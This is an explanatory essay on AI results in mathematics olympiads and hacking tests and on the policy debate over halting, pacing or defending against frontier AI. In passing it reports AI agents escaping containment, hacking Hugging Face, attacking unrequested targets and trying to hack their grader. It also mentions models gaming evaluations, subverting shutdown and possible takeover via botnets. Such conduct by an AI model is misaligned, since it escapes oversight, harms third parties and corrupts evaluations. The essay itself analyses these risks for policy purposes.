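# AI systems that outperform humans at mathematics and hacking, and what this implies for governance

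## What is compared when AI is said to outperform humans

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now match or beat the best human contestants in mathematics competitions and, in several tests, human experts at breaking into computer systems. These results matter for public policy because criminals and hostile states can use the same hacking skills as defenders, and because a system that can do original mathematics may be able to do much else. How much a particular result implies depends on which humans the AI was compared with, the tasks, and the test conditions.

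### Models and agents

The systems in question are general-purpose AI models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then perform many kinds of task. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build one. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model using methods such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a reward or penalty adjusts its internal settings to make good outputs more likely. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more computing power per question and has especially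 improved performance in mathematics, coding and science.

An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a program for issuing commands to a computer, so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal by itself. Its score on a test depends on the model, its tools, the scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools) and the token budget (the amount of text the model may read and write on one attempt). In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, reports that better scaffolding raised one leading model's success on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. To reach a 25% success rate, AISI's best scaffold needed only about 13% of the token budget that an unoptimised one used.

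### Contest problems and research problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the world championship in mathematics for school students. More than 110 countries take part, each with up to six contestants. According to the IMO, contestants must be under 20 and not yet enrolled in post-secondary education. They sit two papers on consecutive days, with three problems and four and a half hours for each paper. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), and contestants must give complete proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum score is 42. More than 600 students compete each year, and usually only a few get full marks, though in some years only one or none does. About half the contestants win medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in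 twelve wins gold.

The IMO's *Regulations* bar books, calculators and computers from the examination room. The host country provides markers from all over the world. These markers and the team leaders assess each script independently, using a marking scheme that the jury has approved, and then agree on a score.

Countries that propose problems must also send solutions, so someone has already solved every problem on the paper using mathematics a school student could know. Contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem. The proposals must also be new, so they should not be in the training data of a model that attempts them on the day. A high score on an old paper, by contrast, may partly reflect contamination, which means that the training data included test problems or their answers.

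With research problems, by contrast, mathematicians may not know whether the statement is true, whether existing methods can settle it, or how long the work will take. They also have to choose which problems to work on. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) point out in *After Math* that mathematicians also develop concepts, ask new questions and unify separate areas of the subject. The mathematician Terence Tao goes further in *Math 2.0* (2026), calling problem solving "only a proxy for more valuable long-term goals".

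A full score in a mathematics contest is some evidence of ability, because nearly all human contestants fall short of full marks. It is limited evidence about research, because organisers design the problems for techniques that a keen school student would know. Some people dismiss contest results altogether for that reason. *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (Bradford, 2026), a high school student's account of the contest world, reports this argument and rejects it.

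### The terms of computer security

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that could let someone do something they are not authorized to do, such as read another user's messages. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it, so called because they have had zero days to prepare. Once they learn of the flaw, they can write a patch, which is a correction to the software, but machines stay exposed until their owners install it.

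*AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between discovering, patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. Defenders as well as attackers exploit vulnerabilities, to test whether a suspected flaw is a real danger. "Better at hacking" could refer to discovery or to exploitation, and a system might be much stronger at one than at the other.

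Testers rely mainly on two kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), the organisers hide a short string of text, the flag, in a self-contained puzzle, and whoever finds the flag has solved it. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a person or an AI agent can safely attempt a whole multi-step attack. One of AISI's ranges has nine flags along the way, so testers can see how far a model got even if it didn't finish.

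A CTF is like an olympiad problem in that its author knows a solution exists. An attacker on a real company's network has no such assurance. Ranges can fall anywhere between the two. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network. Its harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no route that AISI planted. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. AISI ran that test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules meant to prevent misuse or unauthorised actions by a model. Testing without them shows what a model can do, which may be considerably more than the public can get from it.

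### Four meanings of "outperforms"

"AI outperforms humans" can mean that a system does better than a typical person, does better than the best contestant or expert, does something nobody has done, or does ordinary skilled work faster or more cheaply. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

Outperforming a typical person is the least demanding standard. Leading models pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and most adults would fail them. Practising lawyers and doctors have also passed these exams, so the result is no evidence that a model outperforms a specialist. It matters more for what it suggests about untrained people who use a model. In one AISI study, non-experts used frontier models to write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Their odds of writing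 a feasible protocol were 4.7 times those of a group with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

An AI system can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) without outperforming the best contestant. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six IMO problems, which was enough for gold, but a contestant with the maximum 42 points would still have beaten them. Even a model with a perfect score would only tie with such a contestant. This is an example of saturation, the point at which scores are so high that a test no longer separates strong systems.

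Comparisons with experts also depend on which experts are used. On AISI's biology questions, people with PhDs or equivalent experience averaged 38%, and by late 2025 the best models scored up to 60% above that baseline, or about 61% of the available marks. Those models beat the specialists' average, which is a lower bar than the best specialist's score. In hacking tests, the human baseline is often an estimate of how people would perform on the same tasks. AISI grades its tasks by the experience a person would need, from under a year for "apprentice" level to more than ten years for "expert" level. A model that completes an expert-level task has done something the testers judge to require long experience, but it has not necessarily beaten an expert who took the same test.

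When AI does work that nobody has done before, it is compared with everyone who has tried. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. The answer is yes. De Toffoli and Duede accept that the computer-checked version of the proof makes the result certain, but they won't call it a "solution" until mathematicians have a proof that they can understand and use for further work. Their objection concerns the result's value to mathematics, not the system's ability to reach a correct answer.

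An AI system that finds a zero-day in real software may also be the first to find it. That does not necessarily mean the flaw was hard to find, since it may have survived because it was subtle or because nobody had looked.

AI can also outperform humans in speed or cost without being more skilled. AISI found that models can write a detailed laboratory protocol within seconds, while a human expert needs several hours, even if the expert could write an equally good one. The comparison holds only if the quality is equal. AISI scored the protocols on a ten-point scale and had some of them tried in a laboratory. For policy, greater speed or lower cost may matter as much as greater skill. A group that could once afford to search only a few programs for flaws might be able to search a great many, whether to fix the flaws or exploit them.

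If a person wins an IMO gold medal, it is fairly safe to infer that they can also do easier mathematics. That inference is much less safe for AI models, whose abilities researchers describe as "jagged". The same model may excel on a difficult benchmark (a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems) and fail at something basic. Tao finds AI performance "astounding in some directions, while inadequate in others", both inside and outside mathematics.

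### Why mathematics and hacking moved early

In both mathematics and hacking, a computer can often check the result, which is useful to AI developers. If a problem has a numerical answer, a program can compare it with an answer key. A person still has to read a full proof written in ordinary language, as graders do at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but a proof checker such as Lean can verify each step of a proof written in a formal language. In a capture-the-flag hacking contest, a program compares the string that the model submits with the hidden one.

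Automatic checking helps developers train models. A developer can have a model make a very large number of attempts, and a program can mark them and reward the successes without anyone reading the output. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, the check that grades an attempt at a security task also supplies the reward, so it has to be accurate, consistent and inexpensive to run. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a Transformer article by contributors to the international safety report, likewise identifies problems with easily verifiable answers as those where reasoning models have advanced most.

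The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this observation into a general rule in the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The rule holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five conditions that help:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the check tracks real quality closely;
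- solutions can be ranked, and not only passed or failed.

People can also make a task easier to check by preparing for the check. An answer key makes marking a competition problem trivial instead of laborious, and a good set of test cases does the same for checking code.

Wei's boldest prediction is that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The essay's evidence is that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks. But Wei also notes that benchmarks are less likely to become popular if they are hard to check. The evidence is therefore weaker than it looks, since a record made up almost entirely of checkable tasks cannot show how much slower progress is on other tasks. The training mechanism is a better reason to believe a moderate version of the rule.

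Tao says that, besides being checkable, a proof needs no physical experiment, and that an enormous amount of the mathematical literature is available digitally. In his account, these features together are why the leading AI companies put mathematical problem solving ahead of other applications. Hacking exercises are also digital, so an agent that fails on a simulated machine can start again on a fresh copy.

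The same checks make measurements easy to repeat. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model and can test new models as they appear, which lets testers track trends in the length of task that models can complete. But relying on these checks biases measurement toward tasks whose results can be verified. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A check can also be a poor measure of what testers care about. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to find loopholes in evaluations and to distinguish tests from real use.

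### Agreement on scores, disagreement on policy

People can accept all of these results and still disagree about what follows from them. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The signatories state that AI models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics, but they object to AI companies' push to use such problems as a benchmark, which they consider harmful to the subject and to the people who work in it.

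The wider dispute is over what governments and AI companies should do. Some people want a halt to the strongest systems. Others would let development continue more slowly, with tests that a system must pass before its developers go further. A third group would leave the models largely alone and prioritise defences. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they criticise the focus on slowing those improvements as the main way to keep society safe. They want policy to centre on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected component today.

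These positions reflect a problem that the international report calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed. Test scores do not settle which mistake would be worse, because that depends on whether success in a test carries over to real attacks, how long it takes attackers to get the strongest abilities, and how far developers will restrain themselves when no law requires it.

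## The case for halting the strongest systems, or for testing and slowing them

Some people conclude from results like these that governments should restrain the AI models themselves. One camp wants to stop work on the strongest systems, for good or until somebody can show how to build them safely. Another wants the work to continue more slowly, with tests and inspections. Both worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. Both think developers have not yet solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue the aims they intend.

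### From a geometry proof to international restrictions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation, has warned for many years that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, connected with a question that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. MIRI responded the same month with a two-page memo. The argument of MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) goes roughly as follows:

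1. An AI model working by itself produced a proof that the mathematicians who checked it consider a real breakthrough.
2. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, with no specialisation in mathematics. The proof therefore illustrates a wider trend, in which AI can follow long and novel chains of reasoning on difficult problems.
3. AI agents still do best where outputs are easy to verify, as in mathematics and computer security.
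4. Many outputs of AI research are easy to verify too. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic take advantage of this, and senior ones claim to make only the high-level decisions while AI handles most of the coding.
5. Both companies intend to use AI to improve future models with minimal human oversight, and they justify the urgency by pointing to rival labs.
6. Many of the field's foremost experts warn that this race ends with human extinction.
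7. Policymakers and researchers are calling for international restrictions on the technology, and a growing number of political leaders agree.

MIRI's argument relies mainly on mathematics. Mathematical ability is not feared in itself, but it matters to MIRI as a sign of general reasoning, and because computers can often check results in AI research, the same feature that made mathematics tractable for AI. MIRI also mentions that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and that Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release. This is a second example of progress where results are easy to check, and it explains why governments have become interested in testing models, but the argument does not depend on it.

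The argument that AI systems good at mathematics will also be good at AI research is plausible but incomplete. It is easy to check whether new code makes a training run faster, but much harder to check a decision about which experiments are worth the money, and Kapoor and colleagues' agents did poorly at open-ended research of that kind. Still, an AI that does only the easily checked parts could speed up AI research overall, as long as people can keep up with the rest.

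The sixth premise is the least supported. MIRI cites the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for reducing extinction risk to be a global priority. Someone could sign that while thinking extinction quite unlikely. The memo doesn't explain why an AI race would end so badly.

The usual argument is that capabilities are outrunning alignment, and some insiders now share this view. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If AI takes over the research, each generation of models helps build a more capable successor, and people have less and less time to find out what the current one is disposed to do. Mowshowitz's *Quickly,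 There's No Time* (2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano predicted in November that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that he called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

The statistician Olle Häggström argues that AI developers need to stop, not just slow down. He compares them to people driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who need to stop the car because slowing to 50 km/h won't save them. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, adds that the slowdown now on offer is more like slowing to 85 km/h. The comparison fits if developers cannot tell how near they are to a dangerous system. If tests give reliable warning, slowing down may be enough.

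### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have turned the case for a halt into a bill, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and unveiled on 23 September. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their official summary, propose to make it illegal for anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. A system would qualify in either of two ways:

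- it shows, or someone could easily modify it to show, capabilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks;
- it is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. A separate pause on advanced AI development would last until a new cabinet-level agency had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

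The ban also extends to systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). The sponsors' summary does not use that word, but it says the agency would have developers remove dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Reason objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban.

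The first definition of superintelligence has a similar problem. "Matching" human performance is a much lower bar than exceeding it, and the summary leaves open which humans count. A prosecutor could argue that today's frontier models already qualify if the comparison is with a typical adult, but they mostly would not if it is with the best specialist in each field. The phrase about easy modification widens the definition further, especially for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

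The bill would thus ban systems outright based on their general ability, and mathematics is part of the evidence for that ability. The case for acting now relies more on hacking. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that when Sanders announced the bill, he referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both of the summary's examples of dangerous capabilities also concern systems that act against their operators or break into other people's computers.

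The bill has not become law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report, gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress and noted that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing, but the president could still veto it. Reason reports that in November Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the new Congress.

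Cappelletti reports that some of the bill's support comes from inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should take the gamble. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking in a personal capacity, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

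### Could anyone enforce a halt?

The main objection to a halt is that nobody could enforce it. An American ban would bind American companies, but others might continue. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One reason he gives, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

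Enforcement is difficult at home too, more so for research than for training. Training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips that a company would struggle to hide it from a determined regulator, but research into better methods can use far fewer. A ban that covered training but not research would let untried improvements accumulate, and whoever resumed training first could use them.

Sanders and Casar respond by making the ban an aim of foreign policy. They would commit the United States to seeking international agreements, coordinating with allies and using export controls to stop anyone in the world from developing superintelligence. This gives the government a goal, but it doesn't explain why China would agree.

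In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers would resume only if talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

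That makes the halt conditional, which greatly weakens the objection. A pause of a few months to open negotiations does not need a world government to police it, though it does use up part of the American lead, which Amodei estimates is rarely more than six to twelve months. But under a ban meant to last for decades, each country would need some way to check that the others were complying.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

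On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter about the need for such checks. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later reached 1,324. Willison lists Pachocki, Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, among the signatories.

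According to the signatories, the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which the speed of human work would no longer limit progress. Society may then need the option of slowing development to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (letter quoted in Fortune, 2026). The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

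AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, a comparison that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also draws. A company loses ground by slowing down if its rivals race, and gains by racing if they slow down. Each company therefore races, even if all of them would prefer that everybody went more slowly. Promises do not solve this because each company has a reason to break its own, but an agreement that outsiders can verify might.

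Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that the signatories want to prepare mechanisms for future coordination and are not asking anyone to slow down now. This helps explain how so many people could sign, since those who want a ban and those who want a modest delay both need a way to verify it. The letter's central inference is about AI that speeds up AI research, so the relevant evidence comes from mathematics and coding, and the inference would hold even if no model had ever broken into a computer system.

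### Amodei's proposals

Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that takes its title from the letter and gives two reasons for a change of mind. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI. Amodei says this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026 and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

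The second reason is the Hugging Face intrusion. The damage was small, but Amodei is concerned about what the agents were trying to do. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that graded them. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with similar aims could do catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months it might take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A system could use its hacking ability both to cause this harm and to escape its developers' control.

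Success in mathematics supports the first reason indirectly, as evidence that models can do the kind of reasoning AI research needs, but neither reason depends directly on mathematics contests.

Amodei sets out five principles for legislation in the November essay. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

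1. **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess a new frontier model each time it starts to train it or to use it internally, and not only before release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
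3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, much as some bank supervisors do. They would check that safety practices are adequate and that the company follows them.
4. **A speed limit.** After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
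5. **Pacing the frontier.** Models that reach certain capability thresholds could not go further in training or deployment without matching gains in safety and security.

The fourth principle addresses the worry about AI research. Companies have used AI for minor technical improvements for years, so a ban on all such use would be hard to define. But Amodei considers it dangerous for any company to try to have a model build its successor with no human involved. A waiting period between generations gives people time to study the new model before it influences the next. The first three principles apply to both worries, since an evaluator inside a company could look for signs that agents exceed their instructions as well as for reckless automation of research.

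Amodei doesn't favor simply pausing, partly because of the concern about authoritarian states and partly because he believes that the benefits of AI are too great to give up and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In the September essay he also argues that a slowdown is useful only if developers have something to study. In 2023, when prominent researchers first called for a pause, models were too weak to deceive anyone or mount a cyberattack, and studying their alignment would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Current models are worth studying, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

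Lifland disagrees mostly with that estimate. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and that a domestic slowdown therefore cannot be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice can make the risks very small. The complaint seems fair, because Amodei's essay explains how companies can influence one another's behaviour but not whether the best available behaviour is safe enough.

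Lifland has modeled how much a wait of 60 to 90 days would slow AI development, assuming that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. The median delay is about two months for the full automation of AI research and about three and a half to five months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which in the same model delays these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The company has also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, but this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues meanwhile. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a group that wants a longer delay. But even if they are too low by half, the wait alone falls well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Most of that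 delay would have to come from the fifth principle or from an agency willing to extend the wait.

A weakness of the fifth principle is that somebody has to decide whether safety has kept pace with capability, and Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Measuring computing power is easier than judging whether a model is safe, but a cap would also slow useful and harmless research.

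### The charge of regulatory capture

These rules would bind the company Amodei heads and others it competes with, so critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this charge against the November plan, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). As in other industries, an established company can afford audits and licensed tests more easily than a challenger can. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raises the possibility that the companies want rules that block new competitors.

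Some writers who do not oppose regulation share this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race and asks whether the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks it is foolish to say no regulation is necessary, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

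Small companies far from the frontier would be exempt. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum, so that states could pass stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits over harms it caused by failing to take reasonable care. A company that wanted regulation as a shield would probably ask for federal law to override stricter state rules and for compliance to protect it from such lawsuits. The waiting period may also hurt the leader more than its followers, because the leader is the most likely to have a significantly more capable model to hold back.

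The conflict of interest remains. A challenger becomes subject to the rules just as it gets close enough to threaten the leaders, and the details could change a great deal before an essay's proposals become law. But the charge of regulatory capture concerns who should write the rules and who would profit from them, and has little bearing on whether the danger is real. Häggström and Lifland think Anthropic's plan is far too weak, and a wish to protect Anthropic's market share cannot explain their position. The risk of capture is a poor argument against having rules, though it is a good reason for legislators to draft them without starting from a company's text.

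### What both cases need to be true

The argument from AI research fails if skill on checkable problems does not carry over to research. The fourth premise of MIRI's argument would then be false, and a waiting period would guard against an acceleration that was not going to happen. The argument from hacking could still hold, because agents that break into other people's systems do harm whether or not they can improve their successors. It depends on whether models that succeed on test networks can also defeat real, well-defended ones, and on whether the Hugging Face intrusion was one company's failure or, as Amodei believes, a more severe case of something that has happened across the industry.

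The value of a delay depends on how quickly these abilities are growing. Sixty days is a long time if models improve slowly, but not if they double their reach every few months. The value also depends on the lead over foreign rivals and criminals, because an American halt or slowdown protects people only for as long as nobody else has comparable models. It is also uncertain whether companies will reliably hold back dangerous models voluntarily when doing so costs them money. If they do, the case for legal force is weaker. If they don't, even Amodei's rules will need inspectors who can detect when a company releases a dangerous model.

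## The case for stronger defences and few limits on AI models

Many people who accept the test results would rather strengthen the targets of attacks than restrict the models. They have different reasons, and someone can accept any one of them while rejecting the others. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect powerful models to stay widely available, and they want society to be able to withstand the harm. Some security researchers want defenders to have AI agents that can hack, so that they can learn in advance what attackers will do. Advisers to President Trump and contractors such as Booz Allen mainly want the United States to stay ahead of its rivals.

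### AI as a "normal technology"

The resilience position grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly and remained under human control. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that a "normal" technology need not be mundane or predictable, since nobody could predict all the effects of cars and social media.

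Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Methods can improve very quickly, but the other two steps are usually slower. Factories saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, until their owners redesigned them around the production line. An AI system can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely let them learn from millions of crashes.

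One might object that people have taken up AI much faster than earlier technologies. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this comparison doesn't account for how many hours people spend using AI, or for the fact that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot.

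They can therefore accept that an AI model scores very highly on a test and still expect little to change soon. They think that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to resemble complex professional work. The bar exam, for instance, mostly rewards knowledge of the law, while much of a lawyer's work involves judgement that is hard to mark.

Kapoor and colleagues keep the same structure in November 2026, but put more weight on how fast AI is improving and on the need to reform institutions. Their example is medicine, where AI may discover drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years. Technological optimists tend to overlook the trials, while sceptics treat them as the end of the discussion. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

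### Why hacking is a harder case

Slow adoption is a poor defence against hackers, because a criminal can use a new AI system to attack a hospital even if the hospital's management hasn't approved one for its own use. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) had asked whether AI really is normal, and concluded that risks such as cyberattacks could justify keeping dangerous products off the market.

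Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about misuse relies instead on the offence-defence balance, which is whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. Theory does not settle which side gains more. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do.

History gives some support to relying on stronger defences. Software tools that automatically search programs for flaws have been superhuman for years, in the sense that no unaided person could search on the same scale, and many are free to download. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, they still became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could for a time bring down leading shopping sites and search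 engines. The lasting remedies were better software and faster patching, and governments did not restrict access to computers.

AI agents differ from earlier tools, which found possible flaws but left attackers with a lot of work. An agent can adapt to an unfamiliar system and carry out more of the attack itself. Defenders also still have to install each fix, however quickly they find the flaw. The record of earlier tools is good evidence that making a tool public can help defenders more than attackers, but it gives little reason to expect the same of AI without a special effort.

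### What governments would do instead of restricting models

Kapoor and Narayanan object to restrictions mainly because they depend on a single chokepoint. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, with enormous effort, because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for longer, governments would need to control open-weight models, and perhaps also what researchers may publish. A cheaper way of training models could then make these controls useless and leave society unprepared.

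They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it

- restricts an activity because of harm that has not yet occurred;
- burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- bypasses the normal process of making laws.

By this standard, Amodei's proposed waiting period between generations of models is a mixed case. It is precautionary, but Congress would have to pass it in the ordinary way. Whether it burdens the wrong people depends on the danger it addresses. A developer is at most indirectly responsible when a criminal misuses its model, but OpenAI was much more directly responsible when its own agents broke into Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is mostly about misuse, so it has much less force against rules for what companies' own agents do.

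They recommend that governments fund security testing with AI for schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and public agencies that cannot defend themselves today. Governments would also extend bug bounties, which are payments to people who report vulnerabilities, well beyond technology companies, build early warning systems, and quickly share information about new threats. They could do all of this without knowing which model an attacker will use, or whether the attacker will use AI at all.

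Resilience still leaves room for some measures aimed at developers. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention, and think it could help if it gives defenders time to prepare. They also call export controls on chips modest, but of little use for keeping dangerous abilities from spreading. Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing change "can buy valuable time". They disagree with Amodei partly about how much of the effort should go into delay.

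### Can defences improve fast enough?

Relying on defences is difficult because they take years to build, while AI abilities may double in months. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, gives the example of an airport computer that still runs Windows XP, released in 2001, because nobody has updated the software that depends on it. An attacker with AI can try tens of thousands of targets without waiting for a budget or a committee's approval. Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, reports that the security executives Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos said in March that AI finds flaws faster than anyone can fix them.

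Averages also hide the weakest targets. Akshay Joshi of the World Economic Forum sees a widening gap in resilience between large and small companies (Zorz, 2026, *Geopolitics and the cyber resilience gap belong in your threat model*). AI adoption is also fast in some sectors. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, faster than operators can safeguard it. Where that happens, AI gives attackers more targets before institutions have adapted.

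Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that this makes resilience more urgent. If restrictions delay attackers by only a few months, society still has to secure its hospitals and power grids, and the sooner it starts the better. AI can speed up some of that work, including finding flaws and writing patches.

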